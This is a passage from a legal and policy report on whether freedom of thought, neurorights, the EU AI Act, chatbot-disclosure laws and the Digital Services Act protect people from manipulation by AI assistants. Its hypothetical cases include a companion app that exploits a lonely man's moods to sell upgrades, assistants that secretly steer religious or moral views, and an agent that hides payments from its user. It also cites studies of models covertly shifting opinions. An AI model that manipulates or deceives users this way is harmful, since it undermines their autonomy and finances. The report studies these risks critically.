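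The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues proposed a slightly different list: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from bias. In his 2025 book, quoted by the Spanish government website datos.gob.es (2026), Yuste argues that these rights are needed because a technology that can measure and change brain activity will sooner or later be able to decipher and alter mental activity too.

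Chile was the first country to refer to brain activity in its constitution, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The new boundary of hi-tech*. A 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had promoted the change, later bought an Emotiv headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity. He went to court over what Emotiv, an American company, did with the recordings. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. The ruling shows that a court will enforce such a provision against a foreign company, but it concerned data collection, not an attempt to change anyone's mind.

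In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It is not binding (UN News, 2025), but it includes freedom of thought among its principles. It is also addressed to private companies, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the recommendation highlights the risk of products that influence behaviour or make people dependent. Some AI assistants would fit that description if they counted as neurotechnology.

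Several American states have extended their privacy laws to cover neural data, including Colorado and California in 2024 and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. The table compares some of these measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Would it cover an assistant that uses only words? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution (2021) | Brain activity and information from it | Unclear, though the main court case involved a headset |
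| Colorado's privacy law (2024) | Data from measuring the nervous system | Not without a device that takes such measurements |
| California's privacy law (2024) | The same kind of data, but not guesses based on other data | No, even if the assistant worked out the user's mood from their writing |
| UNESCO's recommendation (2025) | Neurotechnology | Probably not, unless it worked with a brain device |

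### Protecting thought without banning argument

Interference with an absolute right cannot be justified by its benefits. If freedom of thought protected against every influence on the mind, then sermons, newspaper editorials and advertising would all violate it, and governments could not allow them for any reason. The Covenant's drafters therefore reasoned that its ban on coercion should not apply to "moral or intellectual persuasion". A court might conclude that the right has to be very narrow, protecting against little more than torture, brainwashing and forced changes to the brain.

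Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, propose a threshold instead. They argue that online manipulation interferes with freedom of thought when it affects someone's mental autonomy in a sufficiently broad way. To decide whether it does, they ask whether:

- the influence or its source was hidden
- the person was vulnerable, or had much less power or information
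- the influence targeted serious and coherent thoughts, or mental processes linked to central aspects of the person's autonomy
- the influence was frequent and long-lasting.

These questions distinguish an ordinary advertisement from an assistant that secretly tries for years to change someone's religion. They suit a long transition especially well because they cover duration. They also cover attempts at influence, which could make a claim easier to prove. Experiments measure average effects, so they cannot show that a chatbot changed a particular claimant's mind. If an attempt were enough, the claimant could use the company's instructions to the assistant as evidence.

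Rollnert Liern (2026) suggests treating the absolute status of freedom of thought as a presumption. Any intervention in a person's thoughts would be illegitimate unless someone could justify it. The right would arguably no longer be absolute, since a good enough justification could override it. But the burden of proof would fall on the company or government, which knows far more about the system than the user does.

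A further option is to reserve absolute protection for the worst cases and leave the rest to rights that allow exceptions, such as privacy. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), lists criteria that scholars have suggested for telling these cases apart. They include how severe the effect is, how vulnerable the person is, and how much control the person keeps over their thoughts afterwards.

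All three approaches seem workable when one person is seriously harmed, but none fits a small change spread across millions of people. If public opinion on a moral question drifted by 0.2 percentage points a year, most users might lose very little autonomy, and no individual claim would reach the threshold.

### Companies and the state's duty to protect

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies run most AI assistants. A person who thinks a company has manipulated them cannot sue it in the European Court of Human Rights. They would have to argue that their government failed to protect them.

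Such an argument succeeded in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A man had sexually assaulted a girl with a mental disability. The Court found that Dutch criminal law gave her no effective remedy, and that the state had therefore violated her right to private life, which includes psychological integrity, even though her attacker was a private individual. By analogy, a country with no law against even extreme manipulation by AI might violate freedom of thought.

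This route is slow, since people must normally go through their own country's courts first, and governments have considerable freedom in how they protect rights. National law can offer a shorter route. Girardi could bring a constitutional claim directly against Emotiv because Chile allows such claims against private parties. When a government itself uses an assistant, for example to advise people on benefits, its human rights duties apply directly.

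Companies also have responsibilities under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine whether their products might violate freedom of thought, publish reports on the problems they find, and give independent researchers the access they need.

The duty to protect is also dangerous because it gives governments a reason to control what people hear. A state could block an AI assistant that criticised it and claim to be defending citizens from manipulation. Rinaldi argues that freedom of thought and freedom of opinion should limit both private influence and government regulation of political AI.

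### Brain devices and ordinary words

Neurorights mostly concern devices that read or alter the brain. A May 2025 draft of UNESCO's recommendation, quoted by The Sociable, defined neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that "directly" measure or affect the nervous system. An AI assistant that works through words does neither in the sense the drafters seem to have meant.

Mantelero replies in MediaLaws that some chatbots and social networks are "quasi-neurotechnologies", because their designers exploit how the brain works to influence behaviour and the systems can change brain function without physical contact. He thinks UNESCO's emphasis on brain interfaces misses this. His argument is convincing for addictive products, but applied to persuasion it is too broad, since a good novel or a conversation with a friend also changes the brain. Whether an influence is wrong depends on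 how it treats the person's reasoning, which philosophical accounts of manipulation explain better than neuroscience does.

Freedom of thought has an advantage here because its text does not mention devices. In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child urged states to prohibit digital practices that "manipulate or interfere with" children's freedom of thought, including through automated systems. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) treats language models as a threat to the right when they consistently present political news from a partisan angle. The paper proposes a way to evaluate models and is not a legal ruling, but its definition could cover unintended slant. In the Americas, the Tech Justice Law Project reports an argument that emotionally manipulative language and addictive design in chatbots engage Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights. Article 13 combines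 freedom of thought with freedom of expression, and Shaheed notes that its protection does not appear to be absolute.

### Whether new rights would add anything

Critics of neurorights argue that existing law already provides the same protections. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* concludes that the European Union's AI Act may reduce many of the risks, and that new neurorights may therefore be unnecessary. But UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), a university's research summary, points out that the EU did not design the Act for neurotechnologies. Critics could also argue that ordinary privacy law might have been enough to make Emotiv delete Girardi's data.

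New rights can also go too far. Some experts Shaheed consulted feared that Chile's plans to ban trade in brain data would hold back innovation. Others warned that hasty bans on altering thoughts could interfere with medical treatment and legitimate persuasion.

Supporters of reform can point out that existing rights have achieved little. Yildirim-Vranckaert argues in *The right to construct yourself and your identity* that human rights law falls short in practice against manipulation techniques such as microtargeting. But much of this failure comes from courts not applying the right they already have, and they could neglect a new right too. Chile suggests that specific wording can help, since its Supreme Court ruled on brain data within two years of the amendment.

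For AI assistants, the critics of neurorights have the better argument. Neurorights as currently written mostly leave out conversation, while freedom of thought already covers all subjects and any method of influence. The UN general comment on freedom of thought that Shaheed proposed would therefore probably help more than another list of rights. It could specify when persuasion by an automated system becomes manipulation and what states must do about it.

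### Three versions of the same case

Suppose a city gives its elderly residents a free AI assistant and secretly instructs it to weaken their attachment to a minority religion. Over several years, many of them lose their faith. This would be a strong case under Article 9 because the city is part of the state, it hid its aim, and the assistant tried to change serious beliefs over a long period. A court could find a violation without deciding whether the assistant was a neurotechnology.

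If a company had done the same thing for its own reasons, the residents would have to show that the state had failed to protect them. The result would depend largely on whether national law already banned such conduct and gave them a practical way to complain.

Suppose instead that nobody gave the assistant such an instruction, but it picked up a slight bias against the religion in training. Its answers about family, illness and death gradually led the same number of residents to abandon their faith. Keese and Leiser's test would be hard to apply, because nobody tried to influence anyone. The residents might not realise they had a complaint, and their claim would probably fail, although they had lost as much as the residents in the other two cases.

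## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban binds companies directly and can apply even when nobody intended harm, so it avoids two of the obstacles that a claim based on freedom of thought would face. However, it covers only manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a slow change in people's moral views probably doesn't count as such harm.

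### Two bans and how they grew

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, if the results are similarly harmful.

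According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original 2021 proposal banned harmful techniques only if they were subliminal and intended to change behaviour. Later amendments extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, effects on groups, and the exploitation of people in difficult social or economic situations. The most important change for AI assistants was that the ban could apply to a technique with a harmful effect even if nobody intended that effect.

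### What an authority has to show

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets both bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's interpretation, Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

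1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
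5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

An ordinary AI assistant easily meets the first condition. The ban covers the company that provides a system and any business that uses it, even if the system is open-source. Research before release is exempt, so a company may build a manipulative chatbot in its laboratory but not sell it.

Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly for viewers to notice. The Commission also lists "misdirection", or drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses, and they need not be hidden. Recital 29, an explanatory note in the Act's preamble, includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The ban therefore covers techniques that would not count as manipulation under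 the philosophical view that manipulation must be covert.

Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. A chatbot that occasionally makes things up by mistake usually falls outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission is less lenient if the provider intends the system for sensitive subjects such as health or elections.

The Commission draws on consumer law to interpret material distortion. An authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to change the behaviour of an average member of the group it affected, not that anyone's behaviour changed. If the system tailors its influence to each person, the authority can consider its effect on a particular individual instead. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour.

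The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity matters, as do the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible. *Recital 29* also counts harms that build up over time. The ban does not cover manipulation that causes no further harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which falls outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose sponsored titles. An authority might well call that a material distortion, but choosing a sponsored book does not cause significant harm.

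The causal link requirement excludes harm that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled, such as depression caused by events in a user's life unrelated to the chatbot.

Article 5(1)(b) has similar conditions, except that an authority doesn't have to show that people lost the ability to make an informed decision. The Act treats children and other vulnerable people as already less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children with praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

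### Manipulation that nobody intended

Because the Act refers to distortion as the "objective, or the effect" of a technique, the Commission concludes that intent is sufficient but not necessary. It notes that a system might learn to manipulate during training. In one of its examples, a company's chatbot is designed to promote healthy living but pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if those users are likely to follow this advice and suffer heart attacks, and the company has not taken suitable precautions.

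The word "purposefully" makes this less certain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how the law treats misleading AI output, argues that the word implies "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". The Commission avoids that conclusion by treating the purpose as a feature of the technique, which a system can adopt without any human intending it. This seems the better interpretation, since the reference to effects would otherwise add little for manipulative techniques. But a company facing a large fine would argue the opposite, and the Court of Justice might agree with it.

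The Commission also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Careful testing and safeguards can therefore protect a company even if its system turns out to be manipulative.

### Lawful persuasion

Neither ban is meant to stop ordinary persuasion. According to the Commission, lawful persuasion is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate it. Such persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent also matters. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if its users have freely agreed to them. Advertising that complies with other laws is not manipulative in itself.

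This standard is quite demanding. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which followed an instruction to hide that it was trying to persuade people, would not have met it. But influence that falls short of lawful persuasion is not automatically illegal, because an authority still has to show that the influence meets all the conditions of a ban.

### A companion app that sells to lonely people

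Suppose a 58-year-old man talks every evening to a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend. The app has learned that he spends more when he is lonely. Whenever he mentions a bad day, it tells him that it misses him and that a paid upgrade would give them more time together. Within a year he is spending €300 a month, a fifth of his income, and has stopped seeing his friends.

Article 5(1)(a) probably applies. The Commission mentions exploiting users' emotional dependency in advertisements as a technique that can distort behaviour. It doesn't matter that the man knows he is talking to a machine, or that the company never told the app to target sadness. The company's sales records could show that its offers work best after unhappy conversations, which would help establish both the distortion and the causal link. The man has lost money and become isolated, and the Commission considers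 such harms together.

If he spent €10 a month and kept his friends, the case would probably fail, even though the app used the same technique. The Commission's examples show how much depends on harm. A companion that makes users so dependent that some become suicidal may fall under the ban, but one whose human manner merely makes it more engaging does not. The Commission considers how many people a practice affects, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. A company could therefore take €10 a month from each of a million users, or €120 million a year in total, without breaking this rule.

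Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help the man much. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, and the ban protects people in a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The article could apply if the app exploited the immaturity of teenagers or the cognitive decline of some older people.

### An assistant that changes moral views

The assistant from earlier in the report, which spent a year giving its users true arguments against eating animals, is a harder case. One can reasonably argue that it uses a banned technique. The Commission says that subliminal techniques can affect "value- and opinion-formation", and that people may be unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on them. The assistant's users don't know that it is steering them, and its one-sided selection of arguments resembles misdirection.

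On the other hand, *Recital 29* describes subliminal stimuli as ones that people cannot perceive, whereas people read these arguments and think about them. "Deceptive" might describe the assistant better. The Commission notes that the Court of Justice has accepted in consumer law that even accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a way that distorts their decisions. The assistant also falls short of lawful persuasion because it never explains its aim.

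Distortion is harder to show. The Act refers to behaviour, so a change of opinion might not be enough, although the Commission's description of impaired choice includes forming opinions and beliefs. Users who stop buying meat have changed their behaviour, but they also know more about the subject than they did in January. An authority would have to argue that they had still become appreciably less able to make an informed decision.

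The case most likely fails on harm, because disapproving of meat is not an injury, an illness or a financial loss. Harms can build up over time, but what builds up here is a moral view. Covering influence on values widens the range of techniques that count, but the other conditions still apply. This coverage would matter if an assistant slowly convinced people to give their savings to a cult, because they would then suffer a financial harm.

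A court could go further, because *Recital 29* introduces its list of harms with "in particular", so the list may not be complete, and the Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with wider harms to society. But the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the highest fines. An authority would also have to take a side on whether eating animals is wrong, and it would be unwise to give a regulator that power.

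An AI assistant may shift people's opinions without arguing for anything. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. The models often shifted the opinions anyway. For example, one made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. In the researchers' simulations of social networks, such biases could grow as people responded to one another's edited posts, and the average opinion could shift much further than a single edit would suggest. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU law may be insufficient to address this. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have trouble identifying either a manipulative technique or a significant harm.

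### Enforcement up to December 2026

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €3.5 billion. Smaller businesses face the lower of the two limits, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

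Authorities have been slow to use these powers. The bans became enforceable in August 2025, the deadline for each country to name its authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight of 27 entries in March 2026. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any action under them.

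The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the bans in August, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office is responsible for assistants whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It would therefore handle a case against ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle one against a small companion app built on another company's model. The Commission also opened an online complaints tool, and 38 more people joined the office, McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

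Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for banned AI practices in September, in sectors including telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). These inspections were not necessarily about manipulation, since the agency enforces five of the Act's bans, including one on inferring employees' emotions (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*).

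By early December 2026, no fine, decision or formal case under either manipulation ban was publicly known. This is weak evidence of how common manipulation is. Companies may be complying, but for much of this period many countries had no listed contact point, and people who don't notice they are being manipulated won't complain.

Time limits could also make slow harms hard to punish. In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for cases that the AI Office handles. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the office would have five years to impose a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Surveys might need more than ten years to detect a gradual shift in values.

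The EU can act faster against harms that are easier to recognise. On 2 December 2026, a new ban took effect on AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which doesn't require an authority to show that anyone's behaviour changed or that the harm was significant. A rule against manipulation could hardly be as simple, because the same words can be manipulative or helpful depending on the conversation.

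### Other laws against manipulative design

Several older laws cover some of the same conduct and are easier to apply because they don't require significant harm. The table shows how they might apply to the two cases.

| Law | What it restricts | Companion app | Assistant that changes moral views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading or aggressive practices that affect what consumers buy | Probably covered, even if each user loses little | Not covered unless it is selling something |
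| General Data Protection Regulation | Unfair or misleading uses of personal data | Covered if it uses data about users' moods unfairly | Possibly covered if it uses personal data to choose arguments |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Covered only if the app is a platform and data-protection law doesn't already apply | The same limits apply, and the problem lies in the arguments rather than the interface |
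| Political advertising regulation | Targeting online political advertisements without explicit consent | Not covered | Covered only if the arguments are political advertising |

Regulators have already applied data-protection law to manipulative design. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they found that TikTok had treated children unfairly by nudging them towards settings that made their accounts public. TikTok has challenged the findings in court. The same law could apply to an AI assistant that studied a user's past conversations to find the arguments most likely to persuade them. It would offer less protection against an assistant that gave everyone the same slanted answers, because the slant wouldn't depend on anyone's data.

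Consumer law fits the companion app best, but it protects people only when they are buying something. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a surgeon whom an AI system manipulates into operating in a particular way. Consumer law would not cover that decision, but the AI Act could.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law to address problems such as addictive design and manipulative interfaces. It planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to apply for some time. If it restricted the exploitation of emotional attachment without requiring significant harm, it would protect the companion app's users even if each lost only €10 a month. It would probably do little about the other assistant, whose users buy nothing from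 it except perhaps a subscription.

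## Laws that make an AI say it is an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has obliged companies since 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, it can be enforced without proof of significant harm. Twelve American states have passed similar rules for companion chatbots. These laws help against impersonation, but they don't require anyone to disclose which beliefs a system promotes.

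### Who has to give notice, and how

The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that puts an AI system on the EU market under its own name. It applies even if the system is free or open-source, or the provider is based outside the EU. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and bots on social networks.

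The duty does not cover autocomplete, translation tools, recommendation systems, or software that helps a customer service worker write replies. The slanted autocomplete suggestions described earlier would therefore need no notice under Article 50(1).

Providers must give the notice no later than a person's first interaction with the system. They can choose its form, such as a greeting, a label beside the text box or a spoken sentence at the start of a call. The system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about what they are talking to.

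The Commission considers several common kinds of notice inadequate on their own. A company can't rely on a clause in its terms and conditions, or on a watermark that only software can read, because users won't see either. A general statement that a website's services use AI is too vague, and so is calling a chatbot an "assistant", since a human can be an assistant too. Even "this system uses LLMs" is inadequate, because it names a technology (large language models) without making clear that no human is answering.

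No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed and attentive person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, applying it only where almost no doubt remains. A coding tool available only to professional developers would qualify, but a chatbot open to the general public would not, because its users may include children and others who don't realise what it is. On this reading, ChatGPT has to tell people that it is an AI, even though most of them open it because they want to use one. A separate exception lets the police use AI undercover where the law authorises it.

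Notices can become so frequent that people stop noticing them. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and advises companies to fit notices to the context. Its guidance on frequency is not entirely consistent, because it says in one passage that a single prominent notice before a person's first use will usually be enough, but in another it asks for at least one at the start of each session. Under the stricter version, someone who opens an assistant five times a day would see about 1,800 notices a year.

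The guidelines call for periodic reminders where people are more at risk, for example on companion apps or when they seek financial or medical advice. They also recommend standard icons. These are easier to recognise but may be easier to ignore, since the security research mentioned earlier suggests people keep noticing a warning for longer if its appearance varies.

A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with the same concession for smaller businesses as in the ban on manipulation. The maximum is less than half that for prohibited manipulation. Anyone can complain to the authorities. A banned system is still illegal if it tells people it is an AI.

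### Agents that act for someone else

The Commission asks more of AI agents, which can book, buy and negotiate for people. An agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If an agent phones a hotel to negotiate the price of a room, it should tell the receptionist that it represents a particular guest. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people must build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

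This is the closest Article 50(1) comes to requiring disclosure of an AI's aims, because someone who knows whom a negotiator represents can infer a good deal about them. But the article itself only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI. The rest is the Commission's interpretation, which a court might not uphold.

The duty also does little for the person who gave the agent its task. Suppose the guest's agent favours hotels that pay its developer. It can truthfully tell the receptionist that it acts for the guest without telling the guest about those payments.

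### American laws on bots and companions

California's older law on bots, in force since 2019, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. A person who discloses the bot is not liable, and the law applies only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Schwartz (2019) points out that public-service bots are therefore largely unaffected. The same would be true of a bot that deceived people about a moral or religious question.

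The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended this law to every bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Each bot would have had to identify itself as a bot on first contact and answer truthfully when asked whether it was one. The bill stalled in committee.

States have been more willing to regulate companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026 and that nine more would take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly. Washington's law goes furthest by also requiring companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human, whoever the user is.

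Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can keep up a relationship over time. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any bot that simulates human conversation. The narrower laws may also cover general assistants. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and the law firm ZwillGen concludes that having this capability seems to be enough for a chatbot to be covered.

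New York's first AI companion law requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, according to WSHU (2025), a public radio station. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The table compares these laws with the EU's.

| Law | Systems covered | Notice and reminders | Enforcement |
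|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Most AI that interacts directly with people | Notice by the first interaction unless obvious, with reminders in riskier contexts | Public authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, bots | Bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote | Disclosure protects the user of the bot from liability | No penalty in the law itself |
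| California, companions | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with reminders every three hours | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, companions | AI companions | Reminders every three hours for all users | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

California's companion law lets users sue without waiting for an official to act, but they must show an injury, which might be hard for someone whose views an unlabelled chatbot had slowly changed. Under the law's condition for requiring notice, a company could also stop notifying adults once everyone recognised its product as an AI.

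In October 2026, New York's governor signed another law to protect minors, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers general assistants as well as companions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans outputs suggesting that the AI is human or alive or has human emotions, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It leaves the earlier companion law in place.

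The new law also bans outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions. This comes closer to protecting young people's values, but a chatbot could still give a teenager a one-sided argument that eating animals is wrong, as long as it used a neutral tone and didn't present the view as its own. That may be worse, since calling something an opinion at least warns the listener that other views exist.

### What people can do with the information

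All of these laws assume that people who know they are talking to a machine can adjust their trust in it. The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and "calibrate their trust".

The assumption is reasonable for some purposes. If a woman learns that the affectionate stranger messaging her is a bot, she knows that nobody is waiting to meet her and may decide not to send money. Knowing that a companion is an AI could also affect how much someone confides in it.

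This assumption is weaker when people have to decide whether to believe an argument, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a label alone does little to reduce persuasion. Like the general warnings in those experiments, the label applies equally to honest and slanted assistants.

The notice will probably also become less informative during a long transition. If most of the voices people deal with are artificial, people will assume a voice is a machine unless told otherwise. By then, it might be more useful to verify and label the humans.

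### What the laws leave undisclosed

The assistant that spent a year arguing against eating animals could begin every conversation by stating that it is an AI. It would then comply with Article 50(1) and probably with the disclosure rules of all twelve states. None of these rules would require anyone to tell its users:

- that it is trying to persuade them, and of what
- who chose the values that guide its answers
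- which views or kinds of answer its training favoured.

Other laws cover parts of this gap. EU consumer law forbids companies from misleading people by leaving out a product's main characteristics, and separate rules apply to advertising. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the developers wanted their models to behave, which may differ from how the trained models behave, so someone who wants to know whether an assistant favors one side on euthanasia would have to test it.

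### A one-sentence amendment

The EU could require notice of intent in the clearest cases by adding one sentence to Article 50(1):

> Any provider or deployer that instructs or trains such a system to change people's beliefs, values or behaviour on a particular subject shall tell the people concerned what that aim is and whose it is.

The sentence has to include deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work. Article 50(1) currently binds only providers, and a political campaign would typically write its own instructions for another company's chatbot. The Act's existing fines and its rules on clear and timely notice could apply to the new duty. The exception for obvious cases should not apply, because someone can know that a shop's chatbot is an AI without knowing that it favours one brand.

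This sentence would cover a campaign's chatbot and the assistant with the hidden aim of turning people against meat. It would also cover a health agency's chatbot that encourages people to stop smoking, but the agency could comply by adding a line of text.

California could start from its bot law, which already refers to an intent to influence a purchase or a vote. Legislators could remove the condition that the bot misleads people about its identity, and require disclosure of that intent as well. That version would be easier to apply because purchases and votes are specific actions, but it would not cover influence on moral views.

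### The difficulty of defining intent

The EU amendment would work much less well for a general-purpose assistant, which has no single aim. Its developer may train it to discourage suicide, correct false claims about vaccines and avoid taking sides on abortion. Each of these could affect what someone believes or does. Hardly anyone would read a full list of such aims, but a developer allowed to disclose only the important ones might leave out the most controversial.

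It is also hard to distinguish aiming to persuade from aiming to be accurate. A developer that trains a model to say vaccines are safe can reply that it wants correct answers, and that any change in people's beliefs is a side effect. A developer that sincerely thought eating animals was wrong could say the same about training a model to say so. To accept one defence and reject the other, an authority would have to decide which questions are settled.

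Several parties may also have different intentions for the same conversation. The developer may want satisfied customers, a business using the model may want sales, and the user may have asked for the best case against their own view. Persuasion that the user requested needs no extra notice, as long as the assistant has no other aim. But the amendment would not cover a slant that training produced by accident, because nobody intended it.

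An alternative duty, based on effects, would require a company to notify users if its tests showed that an assistant consistently shifted people's views in one direction on a subject. This would cover accidental slant, but it would give companies a reason not to test. To prevent that, legislators would have to make testing compulsory and decide which subjects to test, which would take more than a small amendment.

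A more practical definition would rely on records. An aim would count if it appeared in the system's instructions, or if training rewarded one side of a question that the developer's own policy treated as open. Authorities could check this without establishing anyone's intent. A developer could still avoid the duty by declaring few questions open, but it would have to do so in writing, and users and competitors could object.

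## The Digital Services Act applied to AI assistants

A duty to disclose an AI assistant's effects would need compulsory testing, and the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, already requires something close to it. Very large services must look for harm they may be doing to society, including unintended harm. The European Commission put ChatGPT under these rules on 31 August 2026, and they will bind it from January 2027. It is still unclear whether the rules cover ordinary conversation as well as web search, and there is no accepted way to measure how an assistant affects its users' values.

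### The yearly cycle

The strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, the company behind such a service must:

1. assess the systemic risks that come from the service's design and use (Article 34)
2. take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them (Article 35)
3. pay for an independent audit (Article 37)
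4. give approved researchers data for studying the risks, if they ask for it (Article 40).

In the Digital Services Act, "systemic risk" means society-wide harm from a very large service, which differs from the term's meaning in the AI Act. A company must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

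*Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)** reproduces the Act's list of risks. Apart from illegal content, several of them bear on epistemic autonomy.

| Risk in Article 34 | How an AI assistant might contribute |
|---|---|
| Harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism | It draws on a few news sources, and the others lose their readers |
| Harm to civic discourse and elections | It gives slanted answers about a party or a public controversy |
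| Serious harm to mental well-being | It confirms a delusion or encourages an unhealthy attachment |
| Harm to minors | It becomes a teenager's main source of moral advice |

The list doesn't include changes in people's values. A company could hardly call freedom of thought irrelevant, since it is a fundamental right in the EU, but the Act doesn't specify whether a slow, unintended shift in values would count as harm to that freedom.

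*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) makes a good case for including ChatGPT's long-term effects on critical thinking under civic discourse in the Digital Services Act. A search engine prompts people to look at several sources, while ChatGPT gives them one coherent answer. This saves effort but discourages comparison, and over many years it could weaken the habits of critical thinking that democratic debate relies on. The argument is mostly conceptual, since no study has followed users for that long.

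### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

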